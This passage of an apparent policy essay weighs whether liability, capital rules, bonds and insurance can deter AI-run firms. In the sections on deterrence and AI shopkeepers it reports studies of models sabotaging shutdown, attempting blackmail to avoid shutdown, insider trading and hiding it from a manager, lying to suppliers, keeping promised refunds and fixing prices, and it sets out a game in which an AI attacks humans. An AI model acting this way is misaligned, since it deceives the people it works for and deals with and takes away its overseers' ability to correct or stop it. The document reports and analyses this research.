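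The executives may have paused work out of conscience, but they may also have had other reasons. More break-ins could have brought lawsuits and tougher regulation, and businesses might not buy a model that exceeds its instructions. Repairing the test environments may also have required a pause. Most of the pauses lasted only weeks, so they don't show that the executives would have permanently given up a profitable strategy, but they do show that people in charge could stop work before a court or regulator ordered them to. An AI-managed firm would have a similar check only if its owner was paying attention or its AI was willing to stop, and an ownerless firm would have to rely on the AI.

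### Crimes and records in human-run firms

Human managers and employees don't reliably prevent crime. Volkswagen had a controlling family, a supervisory board half made up of workers' representatives, and thousands of engineers. It still sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The risk of prison didn't deter the engineers who were later jailed for their part in the scheme.

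Software could make some crimes easier to prove. A manager can give an order in a corridor and later deny it, while an AI's instructions, messages and payments normally pass through computers that can record them. Bayern's technique partly depends on such records, because the operating agreement can give legal effect only to decisions that someone can prove to a court. Investigators could also run a copy of the software on the same facts to see whether it makes the same choice, which they can't do with a human manager.

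These advantages depend on someone keeping the records and having a reason to read them. Abbott and Sarch warn that investigators may find out what an AI did but not why, and that preserving old versions of the software and its data can be expensive. A firm that controls its own logs could also delete them. Volkswagen's code was in every affected car for years, but the company was caught only after researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

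## Can an AI-run firm be deterred by what it stands to lose?

Arbel and colleagues argue that AI-run firms would have a restraint of their own. Their argument is based on a company they call an A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation, which is managed by AI but still has owners. The owners would have limited liability at first, though Arbel and colleagues would accept wider liability if experience showed a need for it.

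### Why an AI would guard a firm's money

An AI that manages a warehouse needs money to buy stock. It also needs computing power to run, and more computing power lets it run more copies and reason for longer. If it sells a faulty heater and a court awards damages, the firm has less to spend on stock and computing power. Arbel and colleagues call this the resource constraint thesis. AI safety researchers have long worried that AI systems will seek resources whatever their goals are. Under the thesis, the same tendency gives courts leverage, because they can take the resources away.

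How the threat of a loss deters an AI depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. An AI with a goal of its own, such as running the best-stocked warehouse in the state, cares about the firm's money to the extent that the money helps it reach that goal. An AI that simply tries to enrich its owner will weigh a fine roughly as the owner would. It will also have the owner's reasons to gamble when the firm is nearly bankrupt or to keep polluting when detection is unlikely, so a perfectly obedient AI in DuPont's position might have left out the incinerator too.

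### Working out which AI acted

A fine can deter an AI only if it falls on the AI responsible for the harm. In an example from *How to Count AIs*, a user lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with a group of small, cheap agents that inspect nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because her network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, the other systems insist that they followed instructions, and nobody can find the agent that approved the route.

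Investigators would need to know which human was behind the agents. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity. To deter the AI itself, investigators would also need thick identity, which means knowing which pieces of software pursue the same goal. Arbel and colleagues explain why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If people always blame Anna for Betty's crimes, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment never deters Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can take it.

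Their solution is to make the firm responsible for everything its agents do in its name. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and the AI in charge could use it to give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Banks and customers could check these permissions against a public register. An investigator could trace a purchase to a permission, then to the firm and its owner, without having to decide whether two copies of a model are the same agent.

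Voluntary registration works well when an agent has a reason to identify itself. A bank can refuse to open an account without a valid signature, but an agent that breaks into a router won't leave one, and a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot had no chance to ask for one. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't be enough, and would eventually require it for AI agents that deal with the public and penalise businesses that fail to check. Those rules would help the pedestrian, because the robot's operator would have had to register it, but investigators would still have to trace the intruder by ordinary detective work.

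### Would careful firms outlast careless ones?

The A-corp's structure also gives the AI in charge a reason to choose its helpers carefully. Suppose one agent's goal is to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another's is to book one to Copenhagen. If the first controls the firm and gives the second full access, the second may spend the firm's money on the Copenhagen ticket. The first agent could instead let the second research taxis to the airport, then give it more authority if it proves useful. Arbel and colleagues expect this caution to make the whole firm act as if it had one goal.

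Some AI managers will trust the wrong agents. If two agents with conflicting goals both had full access to a firm's money, each would rush to spend it before the other did, and the firm would soon be unable to pay for computing power. Arbel and colleagues argue that competition would remove such firms and leave those whose agents work together, much as it removes badly organised human firms.

This account plausibly explains why surviving firms would be well organised, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect them to be harmless, because a firm can keep its money by avoiding detection as well as by avoiding harm. Suppose careful firms grow by 10 percent a year. Careless firms grow by 12 percent because they skip safety checks, but each has a 1 percent chance a year of a lawsuit that destroys it. If both groups start with the same amount of money, after ten years the careless group has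 about 8 percent more, even though nearly a tenth of its firms have failed. The careful group would have more money only if the careless firms' yearly chance of ruin exceeded about 1.8 percent.

Training can favour dishonest behaviour in a similar way. Batu El and James Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. In simulated elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. The training rewarded persuasion and did not penalise deception, so the experiment shows that competition can increase deception when there is no liability, but it does not test whether liability would prevent this. Arbel and colleagues cite another case, in which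 AI agents that researchers had trained to trade shares developed "pump-and-dump" schemes without being asked to, driving up a price and then selling.

### Giving an AI something to keep

A penalty has no effect on someone who expects to lose everything anyway. If a developer plans to delete an AI system tonight, a court can't deter the AI by threatening to have it deleted tomorrow. Under present law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to switch it off or retrain it if their goals differ. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that further penalties would therefore deter such an AI very little.

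They model the relationship as a game. For humans, "attacking" means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. For the AI, it means stopping humans from pursuing their goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

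The AI does better by attacking, whatever the humans do. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A legal right not to be deleted might not prevent the conflict. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the game with such a right, humans can still make the AI work for them. The AI gets 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it fights, so it obeys. But it would fight if obeying gave it only 900. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect the right for long, because every concession to the AI leaves them worse off.

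Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI might agree to supply a cancer cure in return for computing power, and such trades would benefit both sides. If they continued for years, they could be worth more to the AI than anything it could seize in a single attack. Even an AI that was better than people at every task might trade with them, because maintaining its own servers would take time away from more valuable work.

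They acknowledge that the argument fails for an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, or one that has no use for anything people can do. Even when trade is valuable, each side would attack if it expected the other to. They also suggest making the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous.

These invented payoffs model catastrophic conflict, so they can't show whether an AI retailer would recall a faulty heater. But the point about penalties also applies to the retailer. Damages will deter it only if complying with the law lets it keep something it would otherwise lose.

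An A-corp meets this requirement only in part, because its property ultimately benefits a human owner. Arbel and colleagues admit that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the firm if the AI's goals differ from the owner's. They suggest that the owner of a successful firm might instead let the AI use some of the firm's money for its own purposes, as a kind of salary. If the AI may use a tenth of a firm's $1 million and cares only about its own goals, it stands to lose $100,000.

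An AI with goals of its own might have more to lose in an ownerless firm than in an A-corp, because no owner could take the money out. The lack of an owner therefore does not necessarily mean that nothing is at stake. However, the AI would also answer to nobody who could close the firm if damages failed to deter it.

Stronger property rights could also weaken deterrence. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems inalienable ownership of the computing resources they need to exist and of their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. That might reassure an AI that expects to be deleted. But if a court could never seize the computing resources, an AI that owned little else would have little the court could take to pay damages.

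*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) defends a combination of rights and due process under which people could still shut down a dangerous system. Due process might also help with deterrence, because an AI has a reason to behave well if it can be shut down only after a fair finding that it did serious harm.

### Five conditions for deterrence

For the threat of losing a firm's assets to restrain an AI, five conditions have to hold to a sufficient degree:

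- The AI has stable goals over time.
- Those goals need the firm's assets.
- It expects someone to discover the harm and trace it to the firm.
- It can't cheaply start again elsewhere.
- It is not indifferent to the firm's end.

A small extension of Shavell's calculation shows how they interact. Write G for what the AI's firm gains from a harmful shortcut, q for the chance that the firm has to pay, and A for its assets. Write K for what it would cost the AI to build an equivalent firm elsewhere, and w for how much a lost dollar matters to the AI's goals, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If the damages would take everything the firm has, the AI avoids the shortcut when

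G < q × w × min(A, K).

Suppose a firm with $1 million can save $40,000 by skipping a test on the heaters it sells. If it does, there is a 10 percent chance that a heater will start a fire and the victims' claims will cost the firm everything it has.

| Situation | Expected loss to the AI's goals | Does it run the test? |
|---|---|---|
| All five conditions hold | $100,000 | Yes |
| A new goal will probably (75 percent) replace the present one before victims sue | $25,000 | No |
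| Only a fifth of the assets serve the AI's goals | $20,000 | No |
| The chance of having to pay is 2 percent | $20,000 | No |
| The AI can build an equivalent firm for $200,000 | $20,000 | No |
| The AI is indifferent to the firm's end | $0 | No |

Smaller weaknesses can combine to reduce the expected loss. If the chance of having to pay were half as large, half the assets were useless to the AI, and its goal had an even chance of surviving until the lawsuit, the expected loss would fall to $12,500. Even when all five conditions hold, the AI has no reason to care about harm beyond what the firm can pay.

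**Stable goals.** An AI's goals depend on its training, its developer's and owner's instructions, and what it has stored in memory, and people can change any of these. A firm may keep the same name and bank account for years while its owner replaces the model that runs it. The old model has little reason to protect money that will serve a different goal. Arbel and colleagues hope that AI systems will come to treat the firm's survival as their own, especially if developers train them inside A-corps. That could happen, but nobody has built such systems yet.

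In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and his co-authors explain that the law gains its leverage when an AI's money and computing power sit inside a registered firm. But an owner could have another of her companies pay for the computing power and lease the firm its warehouse, leaving the firm with almost no money. The firm would then be the same kind of asset-poor subsidiary that weakens deterrence in human-run groups, and the AI in charge would also have little to lose.

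Signed records would make many frauds and broken contracts easier to trace. But an AI that wants to protect the firm's assets can either prevent harm or hide it. DuPont's managers had a lot to lose, and some shredded memos. Arbel and colleagues cite simulations in which AI systems sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. A larger stake may therefore make an AI both more careful and more determined to resist investigators.

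An AI that loses its firm could try to start again elsewhere as a copy. Copying a model is cheap, but Arbel and colleagues argue that a copy can do little without resources such as computing power, and they expect sellers of computing power to prefer customers they can sue. Registration fees and capital requirements would make starting a new firm more expensive. These obstacles depend on rules that mostly don't exist yet, and a willing human could help the copy get past them. The owner can also start again by letting the old firm go bankrupt and putting the same model in charge of a new one.

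**Concern about the firm's end.** Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would let someone shut them down. In its initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. According to Arbel and colleagues, o3 resisted less when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown of "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often after learning that the computer held their only copy. So some models act to keep running, at least in these tests. Bankruptcy differs from shutdown, though, because a commercial model may serve millions of customers at once, and the failure of one shop it manages would leave nearly all of its copies running.

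### AI shopkeepers

AI agents have already run small businesses, which gives some evidence on whether they guard a firm's money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over a chat system, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. Claude was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

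Anthropic's report *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude lost money running a shop. Staff talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced a plan to end discounts, but offered them again within days.

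Claude traded with real money, but the money belonged to the companies running the trial. Its failures came from poor judgment and eagerness to please rather than ruthlessness. They are evidence against the idea that an AI in charge of a firm will automatically guard its assets, at least for an early 2025 model. A fine would have reduced the shop's balance, but the discounts also reduced it, and Claude still offered them.

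Anthropic and Andon Labs later gave the shop newer models, better tools and an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. The business did much better, but the agents still missed legal risks. They were ready to agree to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until a staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. A penalty can't deter an agent that doesn't know it is breaking the law, although a capable AI could learn to check first.

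AI agents were running a cafe by 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. In trials like this, the people who fund the business bear the losses, so the results are better evidence of whether an AI can run a business than of whether liability deters it.

Backlund and Petersson (2025), both of Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which an AI starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and has to order stock and set prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a human who tried the task once. But its results varied widely between runs. In one, it decided that the business had closed, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. An agent that can't keep track of whether its business exists is unlikely to respond sensibly to a fine.

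Later models stayed on task more reliably, and some became ruthless. In a second version of the benchmark, the agent trades for a simulated year under instructions to do whatever it takes to increase its bank balance, and its score is the final balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, the highest score at the time. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. It lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version where several agents competed, it persuaded rivals to fix prices with it.

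These results support part of Arbel and colleagues' argument, because the model guarded the firm's money closely enough to withhold a small refund. But guarding money isn't enough to prevent harm. Price-fixing and broken promises lowered the agent's score only if they reduced its income, so honesty would often have cost it money. Andon Labs thought the model had probably realised it was in a simulation, which might have made it more willing to cheat. No real customer lost anything, and the model had no stake of its own in the outcome.

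### Do AI agents respond to the risk of getting caught?

A better test of deterrence would keep the temptation the same and change the penalty. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn (2023) came close to such a test in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. They had GPT-4 act as a trader for a fictional investment company that needed better results. Its manager made clear that insider trading was unacceptable, and GPT-4 later received an illegal tip about a coming merger. It often traded on the tip anyway and hid the reason from the manager.

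The researchers also varied what GPT-4 read about the chance of detection and the possible gains. It traded on the tip less often when detection was more likely, as deterrence would predict, but it sometimes traded even when the risk was very high. The company was fictional and GPT-4 owned nothing, so it was responding to a description of a penalty rather than to a loss of its own. It may have been trying to protect the company, or imitating how people in such stories behave. In either case, an AI manager might take account of legal risk without owning anything, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on its doing so.

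Arbel and colleagues have built an interactive simulation in which readers can change the legal incentives and see how language models respond. They offer it as a demonstration to sceptics, and their paper gives no figures for how often the models obey the law. They argue reasonably that a goal-directed system will respond to anything that makes its goal harder to reach, since AI agents already change their approach when a tool is slow or unavailable. But a slow tool affects the task immediately, while a lawsuit over a faulty heater may arrive years after the sale.

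None of these experiments recreates the situation an A-corp would face. GPT-4 was told of a risk of detection but had no savings, while the vending agents built up savings but could not be taken to court. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to let an AI accumulate money that it needs for later tasks, then vary the fines, the chance of detection and the cost of moving to a new firm. They would also have to check whether higher fines made it take more care or hide more of the harm.

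## Can capital, bonds, insurance or wider owner liability fill the gap?

We can compare the financial remedies using the earlier example of a chemical plant, where a $1.5 million valve cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 4 percent to 1 percent. The firm has only $20 million of assets. The table shows what the firm and its owner together would expect to pay for accidents under different rules, assuming insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

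| Rule | Cost with the old valve | Cost with the new valve | Saving | Does the firm buy the $1.5 million valve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $0.8 million | $0.2 million | $0.6 million | No |
| Double liability, with another $20 million from the owner | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | No |
| Capital of $50 million | $2 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | Indifferent |
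| Unlimited liability, with an owner who has $80 million elsewhere | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check the valve | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, but the insurer can't check the valve | $4 million | $4 million | None | No |

### Minimum capital

A capital rule makes the owners put up more money before the firm may operate. Like damages, it encourages care by giving them more to lose. For this plant, the requirement has to reach $50 million to make the owners replace the old valve. A requirement of $40 million would force them to put up another $20 million, but they would still keep the old valve.

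Even $50 million of capital doesn't fully solve the problem. A firm with that much and the new valve expects to spend $2 million on the valve and damages, while the plant costs society $2.5 million. If the plant earns $2.2 million before those costs, the firm will run it even though it should stay closed. Only capital of $100 million, the full amount of the harm, would correct both decisions.

A requirement this large would also keep out good firms. Suppose a plant earns $3 million, which makes it worth $0.5 million a year to society with the new valve. If its owners have $20 million and can't raise the rest, the rule forces it to close. Simkovic considers this drawback tolerable for activities everyone knows are dangerous, but much more serious if every company with limited liability has to meet the requirement. A single figure for all companies would also be far too high for a bakery and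 too low for a chemical plant.

The money also has to be there when the accident happens. A firm that shows $50 million when it registers may, three years later, have lost it, borrowed against it or paid it out. After oilfield pollution in Texas, there is often little left by the time a bankruptcy reaches environmental costs. As Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer at Haynes Boone, put it, "If the money is gone, the money is gone" (Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026)). How well a capital test such as the one in the Delaware draft protects victims therefore depends on the accompanying rules on dividends and secured loans.

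### Bonds

A bond puts the money out of the firm's reach. The firm can deposit cash or other assets with a regulator, which returns them once the work is safely finished. More often, a firm with few assets pays a surety company, which promises to cover the firm's obligations up to a fixed sum if the firm doesn't meet them.

The broker AssuredPartners stresses that such a bond isn't insurance, because the surety demands its money back from the firm after paying a claim. But if the firm is bankrupt, the surety recovers only what is left, so it has to care how the firm behaves. With a $100 million bond on our plant, the surety would expect to lose $80 million in an accident after taking the firm's $20 million. A fair fee would be $3.2 million with the old valve and $0.8 million with the new one. The new valve therefore saves the firm $2.4 million in fees and $0.6 million in its own expected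 losses, for a total of $3 million, the same as with full insurance.

Such a bond is hard to get. AssuredPartners' *What New Mexico’s Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators* reports that most sureties want collateral worth 50 to 100 percent of the bond and charge 2.5 to 3.5 percent of the bond's value each year. These figures come from a warning to oil producers about higher bond requirements, so they may not apply to other industries. If they did apply here, a firm with $20 million could get a bond of at most $40 million. With that bond, the valve would save $1.2 million, no more than under double liability, so the firm still wouldn't buy it.

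### Oil and gas bonds in Texas

Most Texas oil and gas producers are small. Nearly 5,000 reported production in 2012, most with less than $2 million in annual revenue, though a blowout or a polluted aquifer can cost far more than that. Texas required bonds from some producers in 1991 and from all of them in 2001. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, treated the rollout of the 2001 rule as a natural experiment. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal date depended only on when it had first applied. So for about a year, some firms needed a bond while similar firms didn't yet.

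About 6 percent of producers left the market as soon as the rule applied to them, almost 70 percent more than usual. Most of those that left were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut their oil production by about 4 percent on average, while the largest 20 percent produced as much as before. Fewer firms abandoned wells without plugging them, which can contaminate groundwater, and there were fewer blowouts.

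*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that violations of the water-protection rules fell among small drillers but not among large ones. Theory predicts this pattern, since large firms already had enough assets to pay for their accidents. The evidence on exits is stronger than the evidence on violations, because it uses the staggered renewal dates, while the chart of violations compares the years before and after the rule. But the large drillers are a useful comparison group, because a change in oil prices or inspections would probably have affected them too.

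The Texas results are also relevant to the worry that financial requirements exclude useful firms. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the published version of the study, found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The production that disappeared altogether was expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth.

Although firms behaved better, the bonds didn't cover every cleanup bill. In 2020, 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas and a wave of abandoned wells followed, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. The director of Commission Shift, a group that wants to reform the state's oil regulator, expected taxpayers to pay for plugging the wells. Boomhower notes that bonds in many producing states are very small compared with the possible damage, and suggests raising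 them at least to the Texas level. A bond worth much less than the full harm can still drive out the worst firms, because a surety won't back them cheaply, but someone else has to pay for the rest of the damage.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance requires less wealth from the firm than the other tools do, because the owners only have to pay a yearly premium instead of finding $50 million or $100 million. Full cover at a fair price costs $4 million a year with the old valve and $1 million with the new one, so the firm buys the new valve.

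This works only if the insurer can check whether the firm has installed the valve. If it can't, it will assume there is no valve and charge $4 million either way. The firm then gains nothing by taking care, whereas without insurance it would at least have bought a valve that cost $500,000. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The insurer can make the firm pay the first part of any claim, but that part would have to reach $50 million to make the $1.5 million valve worth buying, and the firm has only $20 million.

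Insurance still affects which plants open when insurers can't observe care. A plant that earns $2 million can't afford a $4 million premium, so it stays closed, as it should. But the plant that earns $3 million also closes, although it would be worth running with the new valve. Similarly, in the model in Boomhower's dissertation, compulsory cover changes which firms exist whether or not insurers can observe care, but it changes how firms behave only when insurers can.

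In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, Oxford law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller set out a proposal for AI-run companies based on compulsory insurance, which they also summarised on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. One of their self-driving subsidiaries might be a company that owns a single taxi, which takes orders and bills passengers itself. Suppose a parent owns 500 of these companies, each with $40,000 in assets. Without insurance, a passenger with $2 million in injuries could collect at most $40,000, and there would be no human manager to sue for the rest.

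Armour and Eidenmüller would make the company strictly liable for what they call algorithmic failure, meaning unlawful acts by its software that cause physical or financial harm. They reject a negligence rule because it would leave many victims uncompensated, courts would struggle to say how careful an algorithm should be, and it doesn't discourage a company from doing too much of something dangerous. They would also deny companies a defence in European product law that excuses a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

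The company using the AI would be liable, rather than the firm that sold it. On this view, the company can usually prevent failures most cheaply because it chooses the software, decides how to use it and benefits from it. That is persuasive for a taxi firm that decides where its cars may drive, but less so for a small shop that rents a general-purpose model, because the developer probably knows far more about how the model fails and is the only one who can retrain it.

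Strict liability alone would still leave the taxi passenger with only $40,000, so Armour and Eidenmüller would require the company to prove that it had insurance before it could register. The minimum cover would depend on its line of business. They think private insurers would price the risk better than a government agency, and that safe companies would pay less. The founders would also have to declare that the algorithm's goals fall within a permitted range, and the authorities would wind up a company that strayed outside it. The registrar could not refuse companies because their plans seemed socially undesirable, since that discretion would create uncertainty and could lead to arbitrary decisions.

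### Underground fuel tanks

Petrol stations are the best test of whether insurance prices change behaviour. Many stations are small businesses, and cleaning up a leaking underground tank can cost more than all the profits a station will ever make. Federal rules of 1988 therefore required owners to show that they could pay for leaks, either with private insurance for at least $1 million or through a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds. Owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and a tax on petrol covered the rest.

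By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its stations had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks, including closed ones.

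After the change, the share of stations with leaks fell by more than 20 percent in Michigan relative to the other two states. Yin and colleagues estimate that Michigan avoided over 3,000 leaks and about $400 million in cleanup costs in eight years. Their data suggest that premiums gave owners a reason to install safer tanks. One large insurer charged about $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over thirty years, a double-walled tank saved an owner more than $5,300 in premiums at present value and cost only about $3,000 more than a single-walled one. Some insurers refused to cover old steel tanks without protection against rust. Under the state fund, an owner who replaced such a tank paid for the work but saved nothing on the fee.

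Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that privately insured owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down. Owners faced federal fines of $11,000 for each day they failed to report a suspected leak, inspectors visited about a third of Michigan's stations each year, and anyone buying a station would normally test the soil. Michigan's leaks also seem unlikely to have fallen anyway, because its tanks were slightly older and a study at the time had predicted thousands more claims.

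The study compares insurance priced by risk with public cover at a flat fee. It does not compare insured firms with uninsured ones, so it can't show that compulsory insurance beats ordinary damages. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) address that choice in a separate paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* They argue that fines after a leak fail because small firms escape them through bankruptcy, that firms ignore safety mandates, and that insurance can succeed despite both problems.

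### Would anyone insure a firm run by AI?

An AI-run firm would be harder to insure than a storage tank. A tank rusts slowly, and an insurer can check its age, wall and leak history. An insurer could ask an AI-run firm which model it uses, how much the model may spend and whether a human can stop it, and could demand the logs. But one software update could make last month's answers worthless, and insurers don't have decades of claims against such firms to learn from.

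In *Revving up AI and directors' duties*, published soon after Armour and Eidenmüller's plan, the Australian legal scholars Locke and Bird call compulsory insurance elegant but aren't convinced that insurers would take the risk. Under strict liability, a victim might need to prove only that the system hadn't done what it was supposed to do and that she had suffered a loss. Insurers would charge high premiums because they would have few past cases to set prices by. Those premiums would discourage companies from becoming fully automated, so insurers would continue to have little data.

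Locke and Bird add that an insurer may be able to cancel a policy after a loss if the company misstated or omitted something important in its application. An AI filling in the application could make such an error. The version of Claude that ran a shop invented a payment account, and a similar mistake here could leave a victim without compensation. Lawmakers can prevent this by requiring the insurer to pay the victim first and then seek repayment from the company, as many countries do for car accidents.

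Since Locke and Bird wrote in 2020, some insurers have moved to exclude AI risks and others have begun to cover them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own yet. Insurers at Lloyd's of London have begun to offer cover through a start-up called Armilla for claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such policies suit a business that uses a chatbot whose error rate an insurer can measure, but a firm in which AI makes every decision is a much broader risk.

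Directors' and officers' insurance pays when someone sues the people who run a company. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes Delaware's proposed AI company as arguably an entirely new challenge for these insurers. If no human runs the company, the policy has no manager to protect, and the company's victims may still need a different kind of cover.

The history of fuel-tank insurance is somewhat encouraging. Private cover was scarce and expensive in the 1980s, but a decade later several insurers were competing for the business. State funds provided cover in the meantime. A government could do the same for AI-run firms, but it would need to charge riskier firms more. More than 30 states still ran tank funds when Yin and colleagues published their study, so a temporary fund with a flat fee may be hard to close.

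Even a willing insurer might not be able to pay. Simkovic points out that compulsory insurance can move the judgment-proof problem from the firm to its insurer, and that AIG needed federal support in 2008 after insuring too many mortgage risks that went wrong together. AI-run firms could create the same danger if they share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 plants, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $100 million accident. If the accidents are independent, it can expect about ten a year and claims of $1 billion. If one flaw in a shared model would cause all of them at once, it will owe nothing in most years but $100 billion in one year out of a hundred. The fair premium is $1 million a plant per year in both cases, but in the second case the insurer goes bankrupt when the claims arrive.

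Insurance is also a poor defence against harm that a firm chooses and conceals. Premiums reflect the claims that insurers expect to pay, so a poison that nobody traces doesn't raise the polluter's premium. If victims could trace only a third of accidents to our plant, the new valve would lower its premium by $1 million, less than the valve's price. Ordinary liability policies also exclude harm that the insured firm expected or intended. DuPont's decision to keep releasing a chemical it knew was toxic was closer to such harm than to an accident.

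### Owners who owe more than they invested

Double liability made bank shareholders more cautious, but it adds too little here because the owner's liability depends on the size of her investment rather than the harm the plant could do.

Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 article goes further and proposes unlimited shareholder liability to accident victims, with each shareholder liable in proportion to her holding, as in California before 1931. Armour and Eidenmüller call the argument convincing and offer this rule as the main alternative to their own plan.

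If liability fell on whoever held the shares on the day of the judgment, rich investors would escape it by selling to poor ones as soon as they heard of a leak. Hansmann and Kraakman would instead hold liable whoever owns the shares when managers first learn that claims are likely, or when victims file them if that comes sooner. Simkovic would divide liability among those who owned shares while the company was doing the harm, according to how much they owned and for how long. An investor who owned 10 percent of the firm for a fifth of that time would owe 2 percent of the unpaid claims, or $1.6 million of the $80 million in our example. His rule suits slow poisoning better, since DuPont's shareholders in 1984 had years to sell before the claims arrived, but it requires a court to work out when the harm happened.

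Collecting the money is harder. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former SEC commissioner, argued in 1992 that investors would get around the rule. A company could raise most of its money through bonds that pay almost like shares, and pay people with no assets to hold the few shares that carried the liability. To prevent this, Simkovic would make lenders and other financial investors liable too, in proportion to what they put in. He concedes that courts would struggle to decide who counted as an investor, and that a company could then lease its equipment instead of borrowing to buy it. A firm run by AI may already rent both its computing power and its model.

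Simkovic thinks creditors could often find a firm's owners, because governments have spent years making tax havens disclose who owns what. Armour and Eidenmüller expect tracing to become harder, since owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies, and this is their main reason for preferring insurance. The US Treasury's 2025 decision to exempt American companies from ownership reporting gives their view some support, because it removed a tool that creditors might have wanted.

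Most of these problems are smaller when a firm has a single, known owner. Nobody has to collect small debts from thousands of people. Unlike the *Bestfoods* ruling, the rule would also give her no reason to stay out of the decision, because she would owe the money whether or not she took part. But the valve is worth buying for her only if she has at least $30 million outside the firm. If the owner is a holding company with no money of its own, the rule has no effect unless it also covers whoever owns that company.

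### Charging for limited liability

Capital rules and insurance both require someone outside the industry to judge how dangerous a firm is. Simkovic would try to get that information from the firms themselves by making limited liability optional and charging for it. At present, limited liability works like free insurance for the owners until regulators notice a danger that the industry already knows about.

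Suppose the charge for limited liability is 5 percent of revenue, or $1 million for our plant with revenue of $20 million. Without limited liability, wealthy owners would buy the valve and face total costs of $2.5 million. With it, they would keep the old valve and face only $0.8 million. Limited liability is therefore worth $1.7 million to them, so they would pay the charge. A bakery of the same size that couldn't do more damage than it can pay for would not. Regulators would see that nearly all chemical plants pay and hardly any bakeries do. They would then raise the price for chemical plants, lower it for bakeries and investigate the plants.

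A firm might give up limited liability just to look safe. Simkovic thinks few would, because the firm would bear the whole cost while any benefit from a lower price or lighter regulation would be spread across its industry. He accepts that this reasoning could fail if regulators singled out individual firms or if an industry had only a few members. Owners without wealth are a more serious problem for AI-run firms. A holding company with no other assets risks nothing by accepting unlimited liability, so it would refuse to pay for limited liability and appear safe even if its firm was dangerous.

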